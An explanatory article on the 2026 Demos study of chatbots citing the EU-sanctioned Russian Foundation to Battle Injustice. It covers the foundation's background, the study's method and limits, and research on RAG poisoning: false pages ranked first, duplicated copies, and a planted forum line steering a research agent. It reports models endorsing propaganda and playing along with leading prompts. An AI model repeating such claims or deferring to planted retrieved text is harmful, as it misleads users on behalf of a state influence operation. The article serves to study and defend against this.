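# How sanctioned Kremlin propaganda reached chatbot answers in the 2026 Demos study

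## Who runs the Foundation to Battle Injustice, and where do chatbots get their answers?

In July 2026 the British think tank Demos published *GEO for Geopolitics*, a study by Miller, Perry and Devine of how AI models handle Russian propaganda. They warn that hostile states can manipulate the web pages that AI systems retrieve and cite. Their case study is the Foundation to Battle Injustice (r-FBI), a Russian front organisation. The researchers took false stories from its articles and asked models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, xAI and Mistral about them. Nilsson-Julien's Euronews article, *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet*, reports that all five models cited the foundation favourably in some answers. About half of the answers rejected the stories. Many of the rest repeated them, treated them as one side of a legitimate debate, or discussed the subject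 without mentioning that the source was under European Union sanctions.

### A human rights group founded by Prigozhin

Yevgeny Prigozhin set up the foundation on 23 March 2021. He is best known for leading the Wagner Group, a mercenary force that fought in Ukraine and elsewhere, but he also ran the Internet Research Agency, the "troll factory" whose employees posed as ordinary people on Western social media. Analysts at VIGINUM, the unit of the French defence and security secretariat (SGDSN) that tracks foreign digital interference, consider the foundation part of Project Lakhta, the name for Prigozhin's influence operations abroad.

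The stated purpose of the Foundation to Battle Injustice was to document human rights violations in Western countries. On its own pages, it presents itself as a non-governmental human rights group that publishes investigations of discrimination, censorship and persecution. Its English initials resemble those of the American FBI.

Besides publishing, the foundation worked early on to promote a candidate for governor in an American state. It began this work in 2021 with Alexander Ionov, a Moscow activist whom US prosecutors later accused of acting under the control of the Russian security service FSB. This account comes from The Insider's *“Pashinyan’s illness,” “looming war with Russia,” and “gas chambers on Mount Ararat”*, an investigation into Russian disinformation before Armenia's June 2026 election.

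Prigozhin led a failed mutiny against Russia's military leadership in the summer of 2023 and died in a plane crash that August. His troll factory closed soon afterwards, but the foundation continued. In *Pro-Kremlin operation weaponises investigative media to claim Ukraine uses orphans*, Jones (2025) reports that Oksana Vovk has managed it since his death. Vovk is a Russian who now goes by Mira Terada and served a prison sentence in the United States for money laundering. The French analysts also write that she "reportedly" manages the foundation.

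It is less clear who Vovk answers to. The Insider's reporters write that the Russian presidential administration now controls the foundation. The internal documents they cite from the Social Design Agency, the Kremlin's main contractor for fake content, offer some indirect support. In June 2025, an employee there sent superiors a progress report that included updates on one of the foundation's "investigations". This is consistent with control by the presidential administration, but also with a looser arrangement in which several groups watch and reuse each other's material.

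### The stories

The foundation's typical product is an "investigation" that accuses a Western or Ukrainian leader of a horrific crime, very often against children. The one in the Social Design Agency's report claimed that Maia Sandu, the president of Moldova, owned a business selling Ukrainian children to paedophiles. Vovk, speaking as Terada, has claimed that a charity run by Ukraine's first lady supplied children to British paedophiles. She gave no evidence, according to *Fake Russian Mira Terada claims that Olena Zelenska’s Foundation supplies children*, a debunking by the Ukrainian outlet Detector Media. Another campaign claimed that the German government planned to legalise paedophilia. One of the stories that Demos used claimed that Ukraine was putting the bodies of dead soldiers into meat products, and another blamed the country's power cuts on cryptocurrency mining by President Volodymyr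 Zelenskyy.

A 2025 video with the foundation's logo claimed that Ukraine was sending orphans, disabled people and the elderly to clear landmines. It credited this finding to Bellingcat, a well-known investigative outlet, and showed a screenshot of a Bellingcat article, but that article is about professional deminers from the Halo Trust, a mine-clearance charity. The video also attributed accusations to the director of a Ukrainian charity for the elderly, who told Euronews that she had never given Bellingcat an interview. Jones reports an estimate that the video got more than 10 million views on X alone.

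That video drew a public denial from Bellingcat and an article from Euronews, so anyone who searches for the claim today can find reliable information. A story that reaches fewer people may never be rebutted, so the foundation's version can be almost the only one on the web.

### The link to Storm-1516

Most descriptions of r-FBI since 2023 also mention Storm-1516, a label Microsoft's threat analysts use for a recognisable way of working, not an organisation. VIGINUM defines such a pattern as a set of behaviours, tools and tactics that a hostile actor uses across many operations. Researchers can therefore describe Storm-1516 in detail without knowing exactly who carries it out.

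A Storm-1516 operation typically begins when a throwaway account or a paid influencer posts a video in which a supposed whistleblower makes an accusation. Foreign news sites, some of them probably paid, may then run the story, which makes its source look more respectable. Pro-Russian influencers and fake news sites spread it further. The first operation that VIGINUM attributes to Storm-1516, in August 2023, featured an invented Egyptian journalist who claimed that Zelenskyy's mother-in-law had bought a five-million-dollar property at an Egyptian resort. Four months later, a man posing as the journalist's brother accused Ukrainian intelligence of murdering him. Egypt's interior ministry issued a denial.

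VIGINUM documented 77 such operations up to 5 March 2025 and concluded that their main aim was to discredit the Ukrainian government, probably to get Western countries to stop their aid. Bloomberg later counted more than 190 fabricated stories, according to Meduza's *Russian disinformation network Storm-1516 is flooding the West with fake stories* (2026). Bloomberg also found that the network was producing them twice as fast in early 2026 as a year before.

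The foundation's best-documented role is amplifying Storm-1516's stories. The SGDSN analysts found that influencers from Prigozhin's old circle pass on these stories almost every time, and that the most active of them are members of or contributors to r-FBI and its offshoot, the BRICS Journalist Association. Some do so within hours of the first posting. The analysts infer from the timing and the ties between these people that somebody probably asks them to do it. The foundation also publishes some of its own "investigations" on CopyCop, a network of at least 293 websites, many of them fake news outlets. The analysts tie the network to John Mark Dougan, a former American police officer living in Russia.

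The foundation may also write material for Storm-1516, but this is less certain, and Meduza relays Bloomberg's finding only as a possibility. The two are hard to separate in one Armenian case. In 2025 a false story claimed that Prime Minister Nikol Pashinyan owned a luxury property in Marseille. The Insider says in one passage that Storm-1516 launched the story and in another that the foundation published it.

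Accounts of who directs Storm-1516 differ mostly in how confident they are. In May 2025, when the French government released VIGINUM's findings, the French Foreign Ministry's *France strongly condemns Russian actors and their intermediaries* (2025) blamed "Russian actors". Western officials told Bloomberg they believe the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service, backs the operation. The gnidaproject blog's *Storm-1516 influencer network routinely promotes Russian drones to the Western audience* calls it "almost certainly" an offshoot of Project Lakhta. VIGINUM's analysts confirmed that people and organisations close to the Russian government take part, but they could not confirm all of the links to the old troll factory or the direct involvement of the GRU unit named in press reports.

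This does not make r-FBI and Storm-1516 the same thing. Demos tested stories from the foundation's own articles, and evidence about Storm-1516's videos applies only partly to those articles.

### The sanctions

The European Union sanctioned the foundation on 15 July 2025, a year before Demos published its study. *Council Decision (CFSP) 2025/1443* (2025) added nine people and six organisations, including the foundation, to a list that the Council of the European Union had created in October 2024 in response to Russia's "destabilising activities". The Council calls r-FBI "a fake human-rights defence NGO" and says it took part in information operations against France and Ukraine, including a campaign in 2023 that accused French soldiers of kidnapping children in Niger just after the military coup there. It also says the foundation has amplified many of Storm-1516's operations since Prigozhin's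 death. The Council concludes that the foundation uses "coordinated information manipulation and interference" to carry out Russian government policies that threaten democracy and security in the Union and elsewhere.

The same decision lists the BRICS Journalist Association and Simeon Boikov, a pro-Russian activist in Sydney whom the French analysts connect to r-FBI. The Council says he paid an American influencer to post a Storm-1516 video with fake evidence of voter fraud in Georgia. The entry for r-FBI gives its web address, so by the time of the Demos study anyone could have checked a source against the European list.

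It is unclear whether the United States has also sanctioned the foundation. Nilsson-Julien writes that it has. But Base's *Foundation to Battle Injustice*, a sanctions-screening record from April 2026, shows the foundation only on European lists (those of the EU, France, Belgium and Monaco) and finds no match on the sanctions list of the US Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control. Washington may have added it in the following three months. Or there may have been a mix-up, because the United States has sanctioned others connected to the foundation or similar to it in name. It had sanctioned Prigozhin himself by June 2023, according to the US Treasury's *Treasury Sanctions Illicit Gold Companies Funding Wagner Forces and Wagner Group Facilitator*. The American list also includes the Foundation for National Values Protection, another body with ties to him (AI Analytics, *The Foundation for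 National Values Protection*). On 31 December 2024, the Treasury sanctioned the Center for Geopolitical Expertise, a Moscow think tank linked to Storm-1516, over deepfakes of US presidential candidates. Only the European listing gives a date and reasons for sanctioning r-FBI itself.

### What a model learned and what it looks up

An AI model can get the content of an answer from two places, the first of which is its training. Before release, a developer trains the model to predict what comes next in an enormous collection of text, much of it from the web, by adjusting billions of internal numbers. The model learns both facts and falsehoods from that text, but keeps no reliable record of which page they came from. The text includes nothing published after the developer stopped collecting it. The developer has to train the model further to change what it has learned.

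The second place is the live web. Many AI systems can search when a question comes in, fetch some pages and use their text to write the answer. A story that appeared this morning can turn up in an answer this afternoon, even if the developer finished training the model a year ago. Miller (2026) emphasizes this route in *AI Manipulation*, arguing that a propagandist who works through live search can change what an AI system tells people "without touching the model at all".

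How to fix a bad answer depends on whether the falsehood came from search or from the model's training. If it came from search, the company can block the site or rank it lower, and the next answer may already be better, but blocking the site does nothing if the model learned the falsehood in training. It can be hard to tell from the outside which happened. A link to r-FBI's website suggests a live search, but a model can also produce an organisation's name, and sometimes a web address, from training alone. One of the main objections to the Demos study in *Haversack of RAG*, from the security blog flyingpenguin, is that Demos never checked whether the answers came from search or training.

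### Models and chatbots

A model is the language system underlying a chatbot. A chatbot such as ChatGPT is a product that a company builds around a model, adding standing instructions, rules for when to search the web, and filters. Software developers can also send text to the model without using the chatbot, through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program exchange data with another. The developer then writes the instructions and decides whether to turn on search. The same model can therefore give different answers to the same question through a chatbot and through an API.

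OpenAI and Mistral both raised this point when Euronews asked them about the Demos findings. OpenAI replied that the researchers had used a model, since retired, that was available only through the API and not in ChatGPT. Mistral distinguished the "raw" models in the study from Vibe Work, its ready-made product, which has reasoning and context scanning built in. Both companies have an interest in making the distinction, but it is real, and we can't tell from an API result how often the public would have seen the same answer. A chatbot may repeat less propaganda than a bare model because it has filters, or more because it readily searches the web and finds material that a model without search would not. Many other companies' products also use models through the API, with whatever safeguards their developers added.

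### How the foundation's pages could end up in an answer

Any explanation of the Demos result has to start with retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a chatbot fetches documents and then writes an answer from them. This is how a web page can enter an answer within hours of going online. A second possible factor is a data void, a topic on which a search returns few or no reliable pages, so whoever has written about it dominates the results. Sadeghi (2025), in *AI and Data Voids*, found that chatbots did well on heavily reported events such as the massacre in Bucha and badly on obscure claims with little credible coverage. A third possible factor is deliberate seeding, in which somebody publishes false material so that AI systems will pick it up.

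These can all be true at once, but only seeding requires that anyone had AI in mind. Prigozhin set up his foundation more than a year before ChatGPT came out, and a page written to fool human readers can still turn up in a chatbot's search. Documents do show other Russian operators planning to influence AI. The Social Design Agency built an imitation of Wikipedia for Germany, and The Insider found that the targets in the agency's internal documents included "training six AI platforms on edited articles", at a rate of 500 a month. The agency is separate from r-FBI, so its documents are evidence only of its own plans.

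## What did Demos test, and what did it find?

Miller, Perry and Devine chose ten articles by the foundation and took 50 narratives from them, about five per article. They wrote prompts about these narratives in English, German and French and gave them to five models. Nilsson-Julien names four: OpenAI's GPT-4.1 Mini, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, xAI's Grok 4.20 and Mistral Small 3.2. The fifth was a version of Anthropic's Claude. Neither Nilsson-Julien nor Miller, in his own summary of the study, says which version, and Anthropic sells several that differ a lot in size and price.

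Miller told Euronews that the claims were "lurid" and had no place in mainstream discourse. Testing lurid claims could push the results either way. A story about human flesh in sausages should be easier for a model to reject than a dull, plausible one about a procurement contract. But serious journalists rarely write about the most lurid stories, which makes data voids more likely.

### Where 3,000 answers came from

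Miller puts the total at 3,000 responses. Fifty narratives in three languages, put to five models, make only 750 combinations, so each combination must have produced four answers on average. Neither Miller nor Nilsson-Julien explains why. Demos may have worded each question in four ways, asked the same question four times, or used two wordings, each with web search on and off. Researchers often repeat a question because a model picks its words partly at random, so its answers can vary.

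If the researchers asked each question four times in the same words, the 3,000 answers would mostly show how consistently the models answer 750 questions. If they instead used four wordings, some neutral and some pushy, the overall result would depend on how many were pushy.

The sample is also narrower than it looks, because all 3,000 answers concern just 50 claims from ten articles, and answers about the same claim probably tend to agree. If all the answers were independent, the margin of error on the 16.6% result would be about 1.3 percentage points either way. In the extreme case, where every answer about a claim agreed, it would be about ten points. This matters mainly when applying the figure to the rest of the foundation's output, and little for what the models said about these 50 claims.

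### Was web search on?

The argument about RAG poisoning, Demos' term for manipulating what AI systems retrieve from the open web, holds only if the models could search it. Miller does not say in his summary whether all five could. Anyone who runs Mistral Small 3.2 on their own computer, for example, has to connect a search tool before it can search.

Some indirect evidence suggests that at least some of the models were searching the web. Miller reports that the answers cited the operation's content through 437 different links. Models are bad at recalling long web addresses from training and tend to make them up, so hundreds of working links would be hard to explain without search. It would help to know how many of the 437 worked and which models produced them.

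Training, the alternative that flyingpenguin raises, is possible in principle. The foundation has been publishing since 2021, so its older articles had time to get into training data. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) reports that other Russian propaganda has reached Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many AI developers train on. The archive held 37 English-language pages from the Pravda network, a large group of pro-Kremlin sites, in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later. But that network is separate from r-FBI, and most of the growth came too late for GPT-4.1 Mini, which OpenAI released in April 2025.

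Asking the same model every question with search off and then with search on could separate the two explanations. Any bad answers that remained with search off would have to come from training or from the wording of the question. A test could also use only stories that the foundation published after the model's developer stopped collecting text. flyingpenguin complains that Demos skipped such checks, and neither Miller nor Nilsson-Julien mentions any.

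### The results

| What the answer did | Share | Approximate number of answers |
|---|---|---|
| Endorsed the foundation's claims, repeated them uncritically, or presented them as a legitimate part of the debate | 16.6% | 498 |
| Discussed the subject without telling the user that the source was sanctioned or illegitimate | 30.9% | 927 |
| Rejected or debunked the claim in some way | 52% | 1,560 |

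The numbers of answers follow from Miller's total. The shares add up to 99.5%, probably because someone rounded the last one down.

The 16.6% covers different kinds of answer. One model might state as fact that Zelenskyy's circle is draining the power grid to mine cryptocurrency, while another might write that a human rights group alleges this and the government denies it. Both answers could help the foundation, and the second may even be more persuasive to a cautious reader, but most people would see the first as a much worse failure. Neither Miller nor Nilsson-Julien gives separate figures for the two.

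Nilsson-Julien writes that these answers engaged with the foundation's material in a way that "could serve propaganda interests", while Miller writes that they "fulfilled the operation's objective". Nilsson-Julien's wording fits the evidence better, because Demos measured what models wrote in response to researchers, whereas a propagandist's objective is presumably to change what the public thinks or does.

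The 30.9% is harder to interpret. Miller describes these answers as engaging with the operation's claims without flagging the source. Nilsson-Julien writes that they addressed the underlying topic and left users unaware that the foundation was a source. Suppose someone asks whether cryptocurrency mining is linked to Ukraine's power cuts, and the model uses reputable news reports to describe Russian missile strikes on power stations. That answer discusses the topic without mentioning a sanctioned organisation, but there is nothing wrong with it. Some of the 927 answers are harmless if Demos counted replies like this, but if it counted only answers that drew on the foundation's pages, all of them left out a source the user needed to know about.

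Adding 16.6% and 30.9% together to report that the models spread propaganda almost half the time would therefore be a mistake. InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of a report in The Observer, reports them separately, with about one answer in six supporting or amplifying the foundation's claims and another 31% using its narratives without mentioning where they came from.

Flagging the sanctions was also a hard test for some of these models. The European listing came after OpenAI released GPT-4.1 Mini and Mistral released Mistral Small 3.2, so neither model's original training could have included it. That training could have included the fact that Prigozhin founded the organisation. With search, the models could have found the listing, but only if they looked up the source as well as the story.

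### Who sorted the answers?

Demos had to sort 3,000 answers in three languages into categories. Neither Miller nor Nilsson-Julien says whether people did this or Demos used another AI model, as researchers often do with so many texts. They also don't report how often two readers put the same answer in the same category, the usual way to show that categories are clear enough to apply consistently.

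The line between treating a claim as a legitimate part of the debate and discussing it without flagging the source is especially unclear. A stricter reader who moved 150 answers across it would raise the 16.6% figure to 21.6%, while a more lenient reader who moved 150 the other way would lower the figure to 11.6%.

An older test shows how much such choices matter. In 2024 NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sites, put 570 prompts about Russian disinformation to ten chatbots. According to the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's *Leading AI chatbots spread Russian disinformation narratives, new research shows*, 152 answers contained the false claim, 29 repeated it with a disclaimer, and 389 contained no misinformation. Lawfare gives NewsGuard's overall failure rate as 31.75%, which is what you get by counting the 29 answers with disclaimers as failures. Without them, the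 rate would be 26.7%.

flyingpenguin also raises the question of money. The blog says that Will Perrin, who helped devise the "duty of care" behind Britain's Online Safety Act, funded the study, and that the report argues for extending platform regulation to language models. A funder with a policy to promote is a good reason to ask for the prompts and the scoring rules, but it doesn't show that anyone scored an answer wrongly.

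### What the average hides

Demos' headline figures pool all five models, and Nilsson-Julien gives no separate figures for each, though none had a perfect record. If each model gave 600 answers, 498 bad ones could mean that every model failed about 17% of the time, or that one failed 63% of the time and the other four only 5%. The first result would point to a weakness that all AI systems share, while the second would point to a bad product that people could avoid.

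Other evidence suggests the differences could be large. Desmarais (2026) reports that the Institute of the Estonian Language asked 60 models 75 questions in three languages. According to that report, the institute judged all four Mistral models it tested likely to use Russian propaganda. Mistral Small 3.2 may therefore have contributed more than its share of the 498.

Results by language are also missing. An earlier investigation by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a London research group, found small differences between languages. ISD's *Talking Points* reports Russian sources in 9 of 60 results each for German and French, and in 12 of 60 each for Spanish and Italian. Those figures count Russian sources of all kinds, so they are only a rough guide to how often the foundation's stories would appear.

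### Meat and cryptocurrency

One of the two bad answers Nilsson-Julien describes came from GPT-4.1 Mini. The researchers asked it about allegations that Ukraine was sending processed human meat to warehouses near the front and to shops at home, and it cited an article by r-FBI as evidence for them.

In the other case, the researchers asked Mistral Small 3.2 about Zelenskyy's supposed cryptocurrency business. According to InternetUA, the story was that senior Ukrainian officials were running a large mining network at state power plants. The model's answer supported the story and cited what it presented as a months-long investigation by the foundation. The answer described a "link between the critical state of Ukraine's energy system" and the activities of senior officials around the president.

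Both answers named the source, which at least lets the reader investigate further. *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), a report by the Global Disinformation Index (GDI), argues that citing a hostile state's website need not be a problem if the answer names the site clearly, puts the claim in context and debunks it where appropriate. But "Foundation to Battle Injustice" sounds like a charity, and the Mistral answer made it sound diligent. A reader who had never heard of it would probably trust the claim more because of the citation.

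The cryptocurrency story is more worrying than the one about supermarkets selling dead soldiers, which few people will believe even if a chatbot tells them it's true. Ukraine does have power cuts, and cryptocurrency mining uses a lot of electricity, so a reader could find the answer plausible without checking it.

Two examples out of 498 show that such answers occurred, but not what a typical one looked like. Researchers and journalists tend to pick the most striking cases.

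### Leading questions

flyingpenguin's summary of the whole study is that a chatbot asked leading questions about made-up stories "plays along about one time in six". A leading prompt takes the false claim for granted or invites the model to agree with it. "Which Ukrainian shops sold the meat?" is leading; "Is there any evidence that Ukraine put soldiers' remains in meat products?" is not.

The blog also objects that the research team wrote every question. This objection is weak by itself, since researchers who test a model nearly always write the questions. The wording matters much more. Euronews (2025) reported that in the ISD investigation, ChatGPT provided three times more Russian sources in response to biased or malicious prompts than to neutral questions about the war. Grok provided the most Russian sources even when the questions were neutral. So if Demos used many leading prompts,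 its 16.6% could be well above what neutral questions would produce, and the gap could be bigger for some models than for others. Neither Miller nor Nilsson-Julien quotes any prompt in full.

Leading questions can be realistic, though. Hardly anyone would ask about human meat in Ukrainian shops without having seen the story somewhere. Someone who has just watched a convincing video about it may well take the story for granted and ask for more details. A good test would include both leading and neutral questions and report the results separately, so that readers could decide which kind resembles their own.

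A control group would help even more. The researchers could have invented equally lurid claims that nobody had published and asked the models about them in the same words. If the models endorsed the invented claims about 16.6% of the time too, the foundation's articles would have made no difference, and the study would only have measured how readily models agree with their users. If the models endorsed them 2% of the time, most of the effect would come from the articles. Neither Miller nor Nilsson-Julien describes such a comparison. The links show that the foundation's pages got into the answers, but not how often those pages changed whether a model endorsed a claim.

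### The other 16.6%

flyingpenguin noticed that NewsGuard also got 16.6% when it tested chatbots on falsehoods about the Australian election in May 2025. In the same month, according to UTS (2025), the University of Technology Sydney, the broadcaster ABC claimed that a site called Pravda Australia was trying to "poison" chatbots before the vote. The blog suggests that when a different country and a different topic produce the same number, the design of the test may be to blame.

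Demos's result could mostly reflect its mix of prompts, if that mix was similar to NewsGuard's. NewsGuard uses three styles of prompt: innocent ones that ask about a false claim, leading ones, and malign ones that try to get the chatbot to spread it. Suppose a test uses each style equally often, and chatbots always reject the claim in the first two styles but repeat it half the time in the malign style. The overall rate will then be one in six, or 16.7%, whatever the country or topic.

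But the match to a decimal place is not evidence for this. Models answer partly at random, so even an exact repeat of the Demos test would produce 16.6% again only about one time in seventeen, assuming 3,000 independent answers. Two tests would usually give somewhat different numbers whether they shared a flaw or had none, so the exact match is luck in either case.

NewsGuard's method also doesn't always produce 16.6%. In 2024, with different stories and older chatbots, it produced 31.75%, so the method does not fix the result in advance. The worry about leading prompts is reasonable even without the coincidence, and only examining the prompts could settle it.

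### Small and ageing models

Miller calls the five models "frontier" models, which is generous because the term normally refers to the most capable models available. GPT-4.1 Mini, Mistral Small 3.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash are cheaper, faster alternatives to their makers' best models. All three came out in the first half of 2025, more than a year before Demos published its study. Grok 4.20 was the newest of the four models that Nilsson-Julien names.

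A smaller model may be worse at noticing that a source is suspicious, and it may also find different sources. Halevi (2026), in *AI Thinks the Internet Is Reddit. We Have 8,616 Answers Proving It*, describes a test by his marketing firm in which several OpenAI models searched the web through the API. When asked about online communities, GPT-4.1, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 cited the forum site Reddit in 298 of 300 answers, while GPT-4.1 Mini cited it in only 6% to 13%. The test wasn't about propaganda, but it is a good reason not to assume that OpenAI's larger models would have found and cited the same r-FBI pages.

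Newer and bigger models don't necessarily solve the problem. GDI reported in October 2026 that Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large repeated contested or false claims from Kremlin-aligned sites in about seven out of ten answers, on topics GDI picked because reliable coverage was scarce. That same month, AI tools from Google and Microsoft repeated falsehoods from a Russia-linked fake video about a US Senate candidate, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*. But Huo (2026) found in *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* that popular chatbots mostly debunked falsehoods from Russia, China and Iran. The age of the models Demos tested is therefore a good reason to doubt that 16.6% applies to current ones, but not to assume that the current rate is close to zero.

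### The companies' replies

The retirement of GPT-4.1 Mini, which OpenAI stressed in its reply, limits what we can learn from the study about the company's current models. OpenAI also said the model was available only through the API. That may have been true by the time Demos tested it, but it had not always been. In May 2025, OpenAI announced that GPT-4.1 Mini would replace an older small model in ChatGPT, including for free users. Even so, its answers in ChatGPT might have differed from those in the study.

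According to InternetUA, OpenAI also said that ChatGPT draws on a wide range of public sources, cites them transparently and filters out harmful content. The filters might well have blocked the foundation's pages. Citing sources would help less, since the GPT-4.1 Mini answer about human meat cited its source.

Mistral's distinction between its "raw" models and its finished product, Vibe Work, is fair but limited. The company told Euronews that raw models leave users free to choose their own prompts and settings. But other companies can also download Mistral Small 3.2 and build it into their own products, and Vibe Work's safeguards don't protect those companies' customers. Running the same 50 narratives through Vibe Work would be an easy way to test whether its safeguards would have stopped the cryptocurrency story. Mistral did not tell Euronews that it had done so.

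An unnamed person familiar with Anthropic said that the company has enforcement systems against misinformation and a team that looks for foreign influence operations. Such a team can catch propagandists who use Claude to write their material, but it is less clear how it would help when someone asks an innocent question and Claude finds a propagandist's website. The person also said that Claude presents a wide range of perspectives, especially when a source may have an agenda. This is sensible in a real dispute, but Demos counted it as a failure when a chatbot presented an invented crime as one perspective among others. Without separate results for Claude, we can't tell whether this happened often.

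xAI and Google had not replied by the time Nilsson-Julien's article came out.

None of the three replies that Euronews reported disputes the counts or the two examples, but they do affect how broadly the finding applies. Miller and colleagues write in their abstract that these techniques are already influencing "the outputs of leading AI services". Only tests of the services themselves can show how often that happens. Demos has run such tests on another subject. For *Electoral Hallucinations*, researchers spent a day during the 2026 Scottish election campaign questioning ChatGPT, Google Gemini, Google AI Overviews, Grok and Replika, all services that the public uses. The same approach would work for the foundation's 50 narratives.

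## How does a page found by web search end up in a chatbot's answer?

A chatbot with web search typically takes seven steps to answer a question. It decides whether to search, turns the question into search queries, gets a ranked list of pages, picks passages from them, puts those passages next to the question, writes an answer and attaches citations. Most of these steps depend much more on how well a text matches the question than on who published it, and often the chatbot doesn't check the publisher at all.

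The following example, based on the foundation's cryptocurrency story, is invented to illustrate how such systems generally work. Someone who has seen the story on social media asks a chatbot, "What did the investigation into Zelenskyy's crypto mining farms find about the power cuts?"

### From the question to a list of pages

Developers usually get their models to search the web for recent events but not for things like arithmetic, so a question about Ukraine's power cuts would probably trigger a search. Without one, the model would have to answer from its training.

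The model then writes a query, perhaps "Zelenskyy crypto mining farms power cuts investigation". The query is a reasonable summary of the question, but it repeats the user's assumption that a real investigation had found something. A more careful system might also search for a fact-check.

Next, a search engine ranks pages. One old method, still common, scores a page higher if it contains the words in the query, and gives rare words more weight. Millions of pages mention power cuts, but few mention Zelenskyy and mining farms together, so those few rank highest.

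A newer method, dense retrieval, turns the query and each passage into long lists of numbers, called vectors, so that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. The score is often the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(q, p) = (q · p) / (|q| |p|)

Here q is the query's vector, p is the passage's vector, and the score is close to 1 when the two texts are about the same thing. The formula doesn't include whether the passage is true or who wrote it, so "Zelenskyy's officials run mining farms" and "Zelenskyy's officials do not run mining farms" would both score well.

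Search engines for the open web also use other signals, such as how many sites link to a page, so a publisher's reputation can affect its ranking. But an obscure site can still rank first when few other pages match.

In the example, the top results might be the foundation's article, two or three sites that copied it, and a news report about cryptocurrency in Ukraine. The European Union's sanctions decision would almost certainly not appear, because its entry on the foundation is about Prigozhin, Niger and Storm-1516 and has almost nothing in common with a query about mining farms.

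### From the pages to an answer

Web pages are often too long to use whole, so the system cuts them up and keeps some of the pieces. *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov, 2026) describes how this works in three open-source research agents, which run many searches for one question and write a long report. One, STORM, joins the pages and cuts the text off at 4,000 words. Another, OmniThink, keeps the three pieces most similar to each section of its report. Either method could keep the foundation's paragraph about mining farms and lose a note further down about who runs the site.

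The system then places the chosen passages in the model's input, usually with their titles and web addresses. If four passages repeat the same story, the model receives all four, even if one organisation wrote them. Few systems check whether pages share an origin. This matters in the Demos study because, as Miller reports, the answers linked to the operation's content at 437 addresses.

The model can evaluate the claim itself only when it writes the answer. It may have learned in training that Prigozhin founded the organisation, or the story may conflict with the rest of what it learned about Ukraine's power cuts. But developers also train these models to base their answers on the passages they receive, since that is the purpose of retrieval.

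The citations come last, and they can make a claim seem more authoritative, as they did in Mistral's answer. The chatbot's rewriting can also make a claim sound better supported than it was. In one of the Cornell Tech simulations, a forum page contained a single line instructing readers to choose an invented Mexican restaurant in Austin. The agent's report listed it among real restaurants, called it "highly recommended" and linked to the forum.

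### Asking in the propagandist's words

Triedman, one of the Cornell researchers, said in 404 Media's *It Is Trivially Easy to Use Reddit to Manipulate AI Search* that many of these systems use similarity to the question as a stand-in for accuracy. Even a very short text can influence a model's answer if it closely resembles the question.

The wording of a question therefore affects which pages the search finds before the model starts writing. "Why does Ukraine have power cuts?" matches thousands of news reports about Russian strikes on power stations, and the foundation's article would have to outrank them. A question about Zelenskyy's mining farms matches the foundation's article much better than it matches those reports.

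A sceptical question such as "Is it true that Zelenskyy's officials run mining farms?" contains the same unusual words and will probably bring up the same pages. The doubt helps mainly later, when the model writes its answer. Demos took its questions from the foundation's own stories, so even neutral wording would have steered a search towards the foundation's pages.

The Mistral answer about cryptocurrency fits this pattern. Nilsson-Julien quotes its phrase about a link between Ukraine's energy system and Zelenskyy's inner circle, and that phrase appears almost word for word in the foundation's article. The model probably had the article's text in its input, though the phrase could also have come from the researchers' question or, less likely, from training.

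Fact-checks repeat a false claim to refute it, so a search that matches the propagandist's wording can also bring up a correction if a reputable outlet has debunked the story.

### One false article at the top

*Synthetic Web* (Shah and Ozgur, 2026) tests how well a model resists a false page once a search has returned it. The researchers built four fictional worlds with 15,476 articles on 77 invented websites, some reliable and others not. The models couldn't have learned about the fictional events in training, and the researchers also threw out questions that GPT-5 could often answer without searching.

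That left 587 questions. Six OpenAI models answered each one ten times with ordinary search results and ten times with a single false article at the top of the first results page. The true articles were still in the results, and the models could run up to 100 rounds of searching and reading.

With the false article present, GPT-5's accuracy fell from 65.1% to 18.2%, the older o3's from 48.4% to 16.7%, and GPT-4o's from 27.2% to 3.8%. The models hardly searched more when the false article contradicted the others. GPT-5 went from 6.45 searches and page reads per question to 6.61. The models remained highly confident in their wrong answers. People who used the same search tool scored 98% without the false article and 93% with it. Shah and Ozgur tested people on only a small sample of questions from one world, but the result suggests that the questions were answerable.

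The researchers call their test a lower bound on the models' vulnerability. It seems closer to a worst case, at least for ranking, because they guaranteed that the false article ranked first, which a real propagandist would have to achieve. They also wrote each false article to contradict the answer to a particular question, and they gave the models only basic instructions, whereas a company can tell its chatbot to compare sources before answering.

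The models also had nothing to check the invented facts against, because the company was fictional. Their training data includes a great deal about Ukraine, so they have more to compare the foundation's stories with.

### 432 ways to build the system

The design of the retrieval system also affects the result. *Influence Factors on RAG Poisoning* (Pereira, Maia and colleagues, June 2026) compared 432 set-ups, covering every combination of two collections of questions, three ways of finding passages, three retrieval depths (the number of passages the model receives), three arrangements of databases, two passage lengths, two amounts of overlap between passages, and two models.

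They used 100 pairs of similar questions, one from each collection. For each question, they chose a wrong answer, wrote a passage supporting it and added the passage to the database. They then used regression to estimate how much each design choice changed the results, averaged over all the others. The table gives the five largest effects on how often the system gave the passage's wrong answer.

| Change to the system | Effect on how often the false answer won |
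|---|---|
| OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b instead of Meta's Llama 4 Scout | +16.9 percentage points |
| Following links between related documents instead of matching words | −14.3 |
| Dense retrieval instead of matching words | −7.3 |
| False passage in two databases instead of one | +6.2 |
| Two databases instead of one | −4.4 |

The choice of model had the largest effect. The OpenAI model was less likely than Llama to decline to answer and more likely to follow the false passages. So two chatbots could receive the same pages and give different answers.

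When the system read five passages instead of two, the false one was 9.2 percentage points more likely to be among them. This is partly because a longer list has more room for everything, including true passages. Whether the extra reading did harm depended on the rest of the system. When the system searched by matching words, reading more passages often led to more false answers, while better retrieval methods limited the damage.

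The last two rows of the table are most relevant to the foundation, because its stories appear on many sites. Adding a second database, a clean copy of the first, cut the false answer's success rate by 4.4 points. Putting the false passage in the copy as well raised the rate by 6.2 points, leaving it about 1.8 points higher than with one database. Good coverage elsewhere therefore helps, but a propagandist can offset some of that benefit by publishing copies.

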